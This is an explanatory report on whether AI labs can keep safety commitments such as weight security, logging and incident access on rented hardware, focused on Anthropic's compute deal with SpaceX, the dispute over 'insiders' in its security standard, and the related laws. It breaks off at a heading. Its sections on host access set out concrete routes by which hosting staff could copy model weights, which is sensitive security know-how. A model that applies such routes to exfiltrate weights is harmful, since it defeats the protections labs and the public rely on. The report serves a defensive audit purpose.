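# Keeping AI safety commitments on rented computing hardware

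## Who rents computing power from whom, and what the labs have promised

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models run them largely on computers they do not own. The developer, or lab, pays a host that owns or operates the machines. The host may be a cloud company, a data centre operator, a government or even a rival lab. The labs have made public promises, called safety commitments, about how they will secure, test, monitor, stop and report on their models. Unless someone arranges otherwise, those commitments bind only the lab. It cannot order the host's employees to lock a door or keep a record, as it can its own.

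On rented hardware, a lab's safety commitments therefore depend on what the lab can enforce technically, what the host has agreed to in a contract and, for the rest, the host's goodwill. The largest current case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and rents from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing lab that makes the Grok models.

### Weights, training and inference

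A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. The lab's software runs text and other data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times across thousands of linked chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. A large training run takes weeks or months, and the software saves copies of the partly trained weights along the way in case a machine fails.

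Inference means using the model after training. The machines hold the weights in memory, take in a user's request and compute a reply.

Training and inference both put the weights on the host's machines, where the chips process them in readable form unless special hardware features hide them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's knowledge and retrain it not to refuse requests, and the lab cannot take the copy back. Inference also sends users' requests and the model's replies through the same machines, which could expose customers' data to the host.

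### Forms of rental

In a shared cloud, the host runs one fleet of machines for many customers and uses software to keep each customer's work separate. The host's engineers maintain the software beneath the customer's own, so they can usually read or interrupt whatever the customer runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft built their cloud businesses this way, although a customer as large as an AI lab can reserve whole clusters for itself.

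A lab can also rent an entire data centre. As the only customer there, it need not worry about another customer's program breaking into its own. But the owner is still present, along with its guards, technicians, network links and power switches.

A lab can also lease a site that a third party runs for it, as Anthropic does under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing power inside for $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini describes this as Anthropic essentially standing up its own data centres, and as a way to depend less on competitors. That is a fair description, but another company still hosts the hardware, and its technicians carry failed drives out of the building.

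### What the labs have promised

Labs publish their commitments in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Their wording differs considerably. Whether a lab can keep its commitments on rented machines depends on four properties.

- Weight security: nobody copies or alters the weights without the lab's permission.
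- Monitoring logs: the lab has time-stamped records of what models, users, administrators and machines did, complete enough to reveal misuse or a model acting outside its instructions.
- The power to stop: the lab can halt its own training or model output when it decides to. The host's ability to cut the lab off is a separate power, and an awkward one.
- Incident access: after a failure, the lab can reach the machines, logs and people it needs to find out what happened.

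These properties can conflict. More detailed logs expose more information to a snooping employee of the host, and hardware that hides a model from the host also hides misuse that the host might otherwise notice and report.

Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November before it sold shares to the public, that it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors who approved a hosting contract on price and delivery dates alone would therefore be leaving out interests they are legally required to consider. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally chooses the majority of the board.

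### Anthropic and SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and with it Colossus, a data centre complex in the Memphis area. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that xAI brought the first big cluster there online in 122 days in 2024 by converting an existing factory. By the spring of 2026 the complex had more chips than Grok's users needed, while Anthropic had too few for its own users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but had grown at an annual rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

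Anthropic and SpaceXAI announced a deal on 6 May 2026 for Anthropic to use all of the computing capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre, which meant more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. SpaceXAI, the host, added in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that the chips were a mixture of H100, H200 and newer GB200 models. Neither company said in its announcement who would administer the machines, who could enter the building or who would keep the logs. Anthropic mentioned security only in a passage about which countries it would expand into.

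Anthropic said that the new capacity would serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* likewise describes the work as mainly inference. Inference requires a model's weights, so SpaceX's machines almost certainly hold working copies of at least some Claude models, although the companies did not say so explicitly when they announced the deal. It is unclear from their announcements whether Anthropic also trains models there or runs unreleased ones.

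Later in May, Anthropic co-founder and chief compute officer Tom Brown announced that the arrangement would extend beyond Colossus 1 to the second site, Colossus II, Verdict reported. In June, SpaceX said the arrangement covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

The extension changed the form of the rental as well as its size. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, but it shares Colossus II with its host's own AI work. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog. A lab in that position has to ask how well the host separates the two companies' networks, storage and staff, which is hardly a concern when the host has no model of its own.

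When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it disclosed that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary since May. It had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings, calculates that the new monthly rate is 2.48 times the one from June. The June count of 325,000 GPUs is therefore probably out of date, though the number of chips can't be reliably worked out from the higher price. The $120.5 billion is a ceiling on spending, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) pointed out, and either side can give notice from early 2027.

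The price and size of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are public, but the contracts themselves are not. In May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing them publicly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the agreements were contracts in the ordinary course of business and that the company was not "substantially dependent" on them. SpaceX did not file them. If the two companies agreed anything in writing about administrator accounts, access to the data halls or evidence after an incident, it is in those unpublished documents. The terms may be strict. Companies summarise contracts in a prospectus for investors, who mostly want to know about money, so the lack of security terms in the summaries is weak evidence that the contracts have none.

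SpaceX's claim that it did not depend on the deal looks weaker now. In the third quarter of 2026, a single customer, which SpaceX calls Customer B, supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic. In the same quarter, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments from a supplier it did not name, and its total compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two sums of about $5 billion but does not conclude that they are the same money. If they are, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's computing power by cost in that quarter.

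SpaceX's management has a strong reason not to abuse its position, since a stolen model could cost the company a third of its revenue. A single technician who has a grudge or a buyer for the model has much less reason to hold back, since they would lose their job at most.

### Other tenants and other hosts

SpaceX also rents computing power to other AI companies. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, which Google called bridge capacity for surging demand, The Next Web reported. Reflection AI, an open-source startup backed by Nvidia, pays $150 million a month for newer GB300 chips at Colossus II under a deal that runs through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). A lab that plans to publish its weights has little to fear from a host that copies them, so Reflection and Anthropic may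 need quite different protections when renting from SpaceX. *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

AI companies commonly rent computing power from their rivals. Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have all invested in the company, use its models as customers, and sell AI products that compete with it. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into its business that would inform their competitive strategies. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and also rents it from SpaceX. Meta may become another supplier to Anthropic. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted press reports that the two companies were discussing a lease worth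 up to $10 billion over two years.

A careful lab should ask of Amazon much of what it would ask of SpaceX. The difference people usually see between the two companies is in their attitudes.

### What it means for a host to reject safety commitments

The charge that a host "rejects" a lab's safety commitments can mean that the host thinks the dangers are invented or exaggerated, that it has no comparable policy of its own, or that it refuses to accept the commitments as rules for its own staff and buildings. Any of these can be true without the others. A property company with no AI models has no safety framework and may never have thought about the subject, yet it could sign a strict clause on who enters the server halls. A cloud company with a long and thoughtful framework could refuse the same clause because it never lets customers audit its sites.

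In February 2026, after Anthropic announced a new valuation, Musk attacked the company on X and called its AI "misanthropic and evil", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He was criticizing the company and the character of its models, not arguing against guarding weights or reporting incidents.

In May Musk reversed himself. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to understand what they do to make Claude good for humanity, and that he was impressed. "No one set off my evil detector," he added. He had good commercial reasons to change his mind. Axios observed that the deal turned idle chips into revenue just before SpaceX sold shares to the public, and that it helped the main competitor of OpenAI, which Musk was suing.

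By November Musk was mocking Anthropic again. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports a sarcastic post suggesting that Anthropic might create the superintelligence it fears. Many people who take the danger seriously make the same criticism, and Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, so the post doesn't show that he thinks advanced AI is safe. But his opinion of this tenant can reverse within three months, and a lab planning its defences should assume he will be at his least friendly.

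SpaceX has safety commitments, but they are a poor guide to how it treats companies that rent its computers. xAI published its Risk Management Framework in 2025, before SpaceX bought the company, and wrote it for its own models. SpaceX is also one of six companies, including Anthropic, that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline Reuters reported in early December. The agreement puts into practice the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. It is unclear whether SpaceX's auditor will examine the machines SpaceX rents to others.

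The most important question for the four properties is whether SpaceX accepts Anthropic's commitments as rules for its own conduct, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. The clearest hint suggests the reverse arrangement, in which the host sets conditions for its tenant. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) collects posts from May in which Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies "taking the right steps" to ensure that it is good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to take the machines back from a company whose AI harmed humanity. Willison guessed that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

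## Sorting the commitments by who controls the hardware

A lab can keep some of its safety commitments on anyone's machines, while others depend on what the owner's staff do. A lab, its board or an outside auditor can separate the two by going through the safety framework promise by promise and asking three questions of each:

- Can the host break it, whether by a decision of its managers, through one employee acting alone or by accident?
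- Would the lab notice?
- Can the lab keep it without the host's help?

Many commitments have to be split into parts before they can be sorted. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, Anthropic plans to collect and keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" once its models can automate AI research. On rented hardware, those logs come from several places. The lab's software records which jobs ran and who started them. The host's management software records when its administrators logged in at a level below the lab's software, and the building's door system records who came in. The lab has only its own records unless the host agrees to share the rest.

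The inventory also needs a separate entry for each place where a model runs. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 Risk Report that it did not monitor use of Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. An auditor who checked monitoring only on Anthropic's ordinary service would miss the lack of monitoring on Claude Gov.

The table below applies the three questions to ten commitments like those that leading labs make. It assumes an ordinary rented machine, without special hardware that hides data from the machine's owner. The commitments run roughly from least to most dependent on the host.

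| Commitment | Can the host break it? | Would the lab notice? | Can the lab keep it without the host's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish risk reports | No, though a confidentiality clause may force cuts | Yes | Yes |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Only by disrupting or tampering with the tests | Usually, by repeating them elsewhere | Yes |
| Train a model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by altering the training data or the weights | Often, by retesting the model and comparing files | Yes, for the lab's own copy |
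| Block dangerous requests with filters | Yes, by running a stolen copy without them | Not if the copy runs elsewhere | Yes, for the lab's own service |
| Halt training or model output | Yes, by restarting a saved copy | Yes for the lab's own jobs, no for a hidden copy | Usually, because the lab's software can end its own jobs |
| Report incidents | Yes, by hiding what its staff did or saw | Often not | Only for incidents that the lab can detect itself |
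| Keep complete logs | Yes, by leaving out or altering its own records | Only where another record contradicts them | Only for the logs that the lab's software writes |
| Keep the weights secret | Yes, by copying them from memory or disk | Probably not | No |
| Preserve and examine evidence | Yes, by wiping or withholding machines | It would notice a refusal, but perhaps not an earlier wipe | No |
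| Delete the weights | Yes, by keeping a backup or a failed drive | No | Only for encrypted copies, by destroying the keys |

Weight secrecy deserves more of an auditor's time than any other commitment in the table, because a theft of the weights can't be undone. While a lab can rerun a safety test on another company's machines and compare the results, it can't apply its filters to a stolen copy of the model or shut that copy down.

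Some gaps have nothing to do with the host. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of that report, points out that Anthropic's offline monitoring still misses some employees and some usage on sensitive clusters. An auditor should record a gap like that as the lab's own so that the host isn't blamed for it. Other controls look like the lab's own but need the host's consent. In 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for protecting its more dangerous models, which included sweeping its premises for surveillance devices and staging mock break-ins, and it would need SpaceX's permission to do either at Colossus.

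### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Labs promise to protect their weights only from the attackers they describe. On rented hardware, whether a lab keeps that promise can depend on whether its description includes the host. Anthropic and one of its critics argued over this in November 2025.

The subject was the ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of weight protection that Anthropic then required for models above certain danger thresholds, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed the attackers it had in mind:

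- In scope: hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope: state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build novel attacks on flaws nobody else knows about.

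Under a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic would guard only against "basic" insiders, who had no access to "systems that process model weights". The footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, shortly before it first applied the standard to a model, and described the change as a minor revision. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

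Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) appeared on LessWrong, the online forum that Habryka runs. He argued in steps:

1. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for those of its own hosts.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude in many regions of their clouds, so copies of the protected weights had to be in many of their ordinary data centres.
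3. If a senior executive at one of these companies gave the order, its espionage team would have almost unlimited access to the machines. The team could make small changes to the entry records, or divert a new Claude server to a machine of its choosing. Anthropic probably had neither cameras in the buildings nor entry records that it could trust.
4. A competent team with that much physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had itself written about what it would take to prevent this, and most data centres did not yet do most of it.
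5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka also thought Anthropic could not rely on the exemption for about ten powerful non-state groups. He argued that a company stealing from its own data centre needs no state backing or novel attack. If Amazon and Google count among the ten, so many other organisations have similar skills that the exemption could hardly be limited to ten groups.

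The fourth step is the easiest to attack. Another participant in the discussion pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, hardware and software that Amazon designed so that none of its employees, however senior, can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people had found many ways into computers they could physically take apart, and that data centre hardware was not yet good enough to stop them. Amazon's design weakens his scenario of an executive walking up to a rack and logging in, but it is much less clear that it would stop a skilled team with an opened server and plenty of time.

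Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with its own executives' support, and accepted that Anthropic would be keeping its commitment if so. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote more directly that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He also doubted that the three companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft while AI remained near its current abilities.

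Clinton's and Karnofsky's answers are compatible, but together they offer less than Clinton's first answer seems to. Anthropic applied one standard everywhere, but on this view that standard did not require Anthropic to defend against the host's own management.

### Who counts as an insider

The May update answers Habryka only if a host's staff count as "insiders". Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He and they thought the exclusion would then cover some 50 to 100 people, while he estimated that Karnofsky's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat, which he read as closer to his own view, and argued that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. He did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access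 to the weights, and thought that fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition.

Habryka was counting everyone who could gain access to the machines, while Karnofsky was counting everyone with permission to handle the weights. The policy's wording, "access to systems that process model weights", fits Habryka's count better, and Karnofsky admitted that even after asking around he was not sure why Anthropic had chosen it.

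Karnofsky's reading also made the promise harder to keep. A host's technician who can open a server but has no permission to touch the weights would no longer be an excluded insider, so the standard would require protection against that technician. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected.

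The same guards, locks and servers can thus satisfy the policy or violate it, depending on one undefined word:

| Meaning of "insiders" | Does the standard cover a host's technicians and executives? | If a host could take the weights, did Anthropic keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| People who work at Anthropic | Yes, both | No |
| Anyone with access to machines that process the weights | It excludes most of those able to steal them | Yes |
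| Anyone with permission to handle the weights | It covers technicians, and executives unless they have permission | No, if a technician could do it |

Habryka had the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and its explanation of the May change referred to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. Anthropic also had hosts in mind when it wrote the policy, because another clause required it to document how models would meet the standard in "a third-party partner's environment". It could easily have excluded those partners' staff in that clause if it had meant to. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic broke the promise, because that depends on its protections inside the three clouds, and Clinton would not discuss specific partnerships in public.

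Another objection to excluding insiders, raised by a commenter on Clinton's exchange with Habryka, is that outside criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. A lab that cannot withstand its insiders may therefore not withstand the cybercrime groups it lists as in scope. On rented hardware, the same argument applies to the accounts of the host's administrators, who may fall for a fake login page without meaning the lab any harm.

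Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading of the policy. These are one person's guesses, made six months before Anthropic rented hardware from SpaceX.

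In an exchange on Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that there was almost no chance that Microsoft had an espionage team attacking its own American customers. Stealing from them would be a crime, he said, executives would go to prison, and the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any possible gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for less gain. He imagined a near future in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights made Microsoft ten percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent. On those figures, the theft would be worth about 3 percent of the company's value. It would pay unless getting caught cost more than about 30 percent of that value, leaving aside the executives' own fear of prison. This depends heavily on the chance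 of getting caught, which is one reason for a lab to care about entry records and cameras as well as encryption.

Both sides made concessions. Habryka wrote that hosting Claude in these clouds was not especially reckless and that Anthropic's broad reading of "insider" was not "wholly inconsistent". He also wrote that a lab could reasonably decide not to defend against major American competitors at this stage, provided it told people. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy. He also concluded that such detailed commitments were probably a mistake, since a lab can't know in advance which measures will matter most.

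Habryka proposed three fixes, in order of preference. Anthropic could openly exempt the major compute providers, use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider".

### What Anthropic now promises about hosts

Anthropic did none of these in the next version of the policy, a complete rewrite in February 2026 that dropped the list of attackers. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders moved to that month's Risk Report, with almost the same definition as before, and Anthropic still counted corporate espionage among the threats it defended against. Anthropic added that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." It did not say whether the people who run its hosts' data centres counted as insiders.

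The policy in force since July 2026, version 3.4, has no clause on hosts. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep making it hard for individuals and small teams to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to document how models meet the standard on a partner's machines. It also drops two commitments from 2025 that would have been hard to carry out on rented hardware: to pause training a comparable or more capable model until the security standard was in place, and to delete weights that the company could not protect. Anthropic now commits to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, although it remains free to pause at other times.

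One officer at Anthropic must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, is surely a major contract too. But the policy has no rules for hosts, so the officer has very little to check the agreement against.

The Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, may be more useful to an auditor. Anthropic must either maintain the safeguards as described in them or report noteworthy changes. The February report lists ten controls on the weights, and most of them restrain outsiders or Anthropic's own staff. For example, a second employee has to approve access, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that hold weights. But a technician could remove a drive without logging in. Limits on how fast data can leave the network might slow down a thief at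 the host who sends the weights out over the lab's connection, but they wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

These reports also leave gaps in time and in detail. The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026 (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), but SpaceX was due to finish delivering Anthropic's capacity only in December. Anthropic may also redact the public version to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so a confidentiality clause in a hosting contract could keep the host's security arrangements out of that version. Anthropic has to disclose that it has redacted something, and an auditor should ask for the missing text.

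Anthropic's most direct public statement about hosts is in its Transparency Hub, a web page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. According to the July 2026 version, companies that store, process or host Anthropic's data or infrastructure must accept extra contract terms that require a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. Those terms should apply to SpaceX. They are useful, but a general security certificate may show only that a company controls access to its server halls, not whether its chief executive could order an exception.

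### RAND's five security levels

Version 3.4 contains a more demanding standard, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but declines to adopt alone. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop:

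- SL1: amateurs, comparable to one capable person with a few days and up to $1,000.
- SL2: professional opportunists, comparable to one specialist with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million, and either major hacking infrastructure or existing access to the organisation.
- SL4: routine operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, comparable to a hundred professionals with a year and up to $10 million.
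- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions, comparable to a thousand people with years to work and up to $1 billion.

A host does not fit neatly on this scale. A lone technician at the host belongs at SL3, because existing access makes up for a small budget. A large technology company that decided to steal its tenant's weights would have the money and staff of an attacker at SL4 or above, and it would already have the physical access that most such attackers would have to spend money to get. A lab that claims a RAND level for its rented machines should therefore explain whether it assessed the host as part of its defences or as a possible attacker.

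Anthropic's recommendation makes an exception for developers under a credible, industry-wide safety regime, who would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. SpaceX, as the owner of xAI, could in principle qualify. But Anthropic means a regime that enforces its safety recommendations, and the voluntary accord that both companies have joined falls far short of that.

### The other labs' frameworks

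Anthropic is not unusual in saying nothing about hosts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists weight security among the elements they share. Four of the twelve frameworks come from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which belong to corporate groups that now rent computing power to Anthropic. These companies wrote their frameworks mainly for their own models, so a tenant can't assume that its weights get the same care.

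Google DeepMind refers directly to RAND's levels in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. It recommends roughly SL2 for models with most of the dangerous abilities it tracks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND counts insiders among the attackers at SL3, so at that level the question of whose staff are insiders comes up again for any machines Google rents.

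OpenAI takes a different approach in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. For models it rates as highly capable in a dangerous area, it describes the kinds of control it expects, including layered defences, access management, supply-chain security and independent audits. A host would presumably count as part of the supply chain.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of 2025 is the shortest on the subject and, read literally, the broadest. It aims for security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. A hosting company is a non-state actor, and so is its night-shift technician. xAI trains Grok on its own group's machines, so it had little reason to wonder how the phrase would apply to a landlord. Anthropic could reasonably ask SpaceX to guard Claude to the same standard.

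None of the three has a clause as direct as the one on third-party environments that Anthropic dropped.

### Legal duties to secure the weights

A lab can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. It has less freedom under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to the largest developers of the most capable models. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. The framework has to cover how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", so it makes little difference whether a hosting company's technician counts as an insider.

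However, the law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer can comply by accurately describing modest security and then providing it. If a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with any of these contracts.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers the protection of weights. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Habryka and Karnofsky argued about, remains voluntary, as Anthropic explains in its Transparency Hub. An auditor should therefore begin the inventory with the Compliance Framework.

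The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, with no exception for rented infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice gives providers a voluntary way to show they comply. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, and keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights. They must also encrypt stored weights, restrict entry to data centres to the staff who need it, and have the sites inspected regularly. Where appropriate, they should use confidential computing, which relies on hardware that protects data even while processing it. They may instead choose other measures that achieve the same aims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety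 and security, which contains these rules. METR has published an example framework based mainly on that chapter, which would make a good first draft of an inventory.

A company that rents hardware keeps these duties. California's law binds the company that trained the model, and the EU's binds the company that puts it on the European market. SpaceX's AI subsidiary has its own duties for Grok, but Anthropic must secure Claude and report serious incidents to the authorities wherever Claude runs. Anthropic can pay SpaceX to do some of the work, and can claim damages if SpaceX does it badly, but a regulator will still ask Anthropic for an explanation. To carry out the Code's inspections at Colossus, Anthropic needs SpaceX either to let Anthropic's inspectors in or to send its own and share what they find.

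## Judging what a host's staff and managers could do

Anyone inspecting Colossus for Anthropic will need to know which people at SpaceX could copy or tamper with the models there, and how. That depends partly on what each person can access. It also depends on whether they are acting alone or on the company's orders, because background checks and entry logs are much better at stopping a dishonest employee than a dishonest company.

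### Six kinds of access

A host can reach a rented machine in several ways, often through different departments:

- The building: guards, technicians and contractors can walk up to the racks. Someone with an open server in front of them can pull out a drive, attach a device to the circuits between processor and memory, or switch the machine off.
- The server and its management controller: most servers contain a second, much smaller computer with its own network connection, which runs even when the main processors are off. Administrators use it to restart the server, watch its screen remotely and replace its firmware, the built-in software that starts before anything the tenant installs. Altered firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the tenant's software.
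- The virtual machine layer: many clouds use a program called a hypervisor to divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally copy a virtual machine's entire memory, and the tenant's software would struggle to notice. A tenant that rents whole servers can often do without this layer, but the host may still control the management controller.
- Storage: drives and backups hold the weights when no machine is using them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one modern server drive. Encryption protects the files only from people who can't get the key.
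- The network: the host's engineers run the switches and cables, so they can copy traffic as it passes or cut the lab off. Machines in a training cluster often exchange data unencrypted for speed.
- Repair and disposal: parts fail constantly in a cluster of several hundred thousand chips. A failed drive may still hold readable data, and a replacement part may arrive with altered firmware. Technicians handle both every day, so neither looks suspicious.

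A large model runs on many chips at once, each holding only a slice of the weights, so a thief who reads one chip's memory may get only a fragment. A complete copy in the storage that the machines load the model from is a much better target.

SpaceX owns Colossus, so it presumably controls the building, the power and the repairs. An auditor should also ask who holds the passwords to the management controllers, because anyone who has them can remotely do much of what a technician can do on site.

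### Four host insiders

A technician acting alone is the easiest host insider to stop. Technicians can open servers and carry parts away, but they usually have no encryption keys and may not know which machine holds what. They also work near cameras and colleagues. A technician is more likely to steal a failed drive than to read the memory of a running server.

An administrator with high privileges can reach thousands of machines without entering the building. Administrators may control the hypervisor, the management controllers and the network, and sometimes the logs of their own activity. They can also copy data without leaving physical evidence such as missing hardware.

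A team acting on a manager's order can combine all six kinds of access. The manager can choose people with the right skills, buy them specialist equipment, schedule the job for a quiet night and record it as maintenance. At SpaceX, someone near the top has authority over both the people who run the machines and the Grok developers who would benefit from Claude's weights.

Staff acting under government orders are even harder to stop, because they may be honest and loyal to the tenant but legally unable to refuse. They may also have to keep the orders secret. US courts, for example, can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's files and forbid it to tell the customer. A government can also lend its own experts to do the difficult parts.

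Hosts commonly rely on three controls: background checks on staff, two-person rules that forbid anyone to do sensitive work alone, and records of who entered a room or logged in to a system.

| Host insider | Vetting | Two-person rules | Access records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician acting alone | Finds past crimes, but not a later grudge or bribe | Work well if the second person watches | Work well if someone compares them with repair orders |
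| Administrator with high privileges | Has the same limits | Work well if the second person understands the commands | Work only if the administrator can't edit them |
| Team acting on a manager's order | Fails, because the manager picks the team | Fail, because both people have the same boss | Mostly fail, because the entries look like authorised work |
| Staff compelled by a government | Mostly fails, because honest staff must obey too | Fail if the law binds both people | May record the access, but the host may have to hide it from the lab |

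These controls check whether employees are doing what the company wants, so they don't stop a company that wants the weights itself. An employee who passes the background check and follows instructions would take the weights if told to. The second person in the room would have no reason to object to properly authorised work, and the records would show that two approved people carried out a scheduled repair.

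A lab can fix some of this by not leaving all the controls to the host. The second person could work for the lab. The door system could send the lab a copy of each entry as it happens, so that nobody at the host can later change the record unnoticed. The lab could own the cameras in its section of the building. All of these measures need the host's consent, and none would stop a government with a court order.

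Unlike a lone thief, a dishonest manager also runs the risk that someone else who knows about the theft will talk. Suppose six people took part, and each had a 5 percent chance of talking in any given year. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 26 percent in the first year and 60 percent over three years. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation gives some reason to think that legal protection and a safe channel for whistleblowers at the host would protect better against its managers than adding another lock.

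### The fired engineers at Opexus

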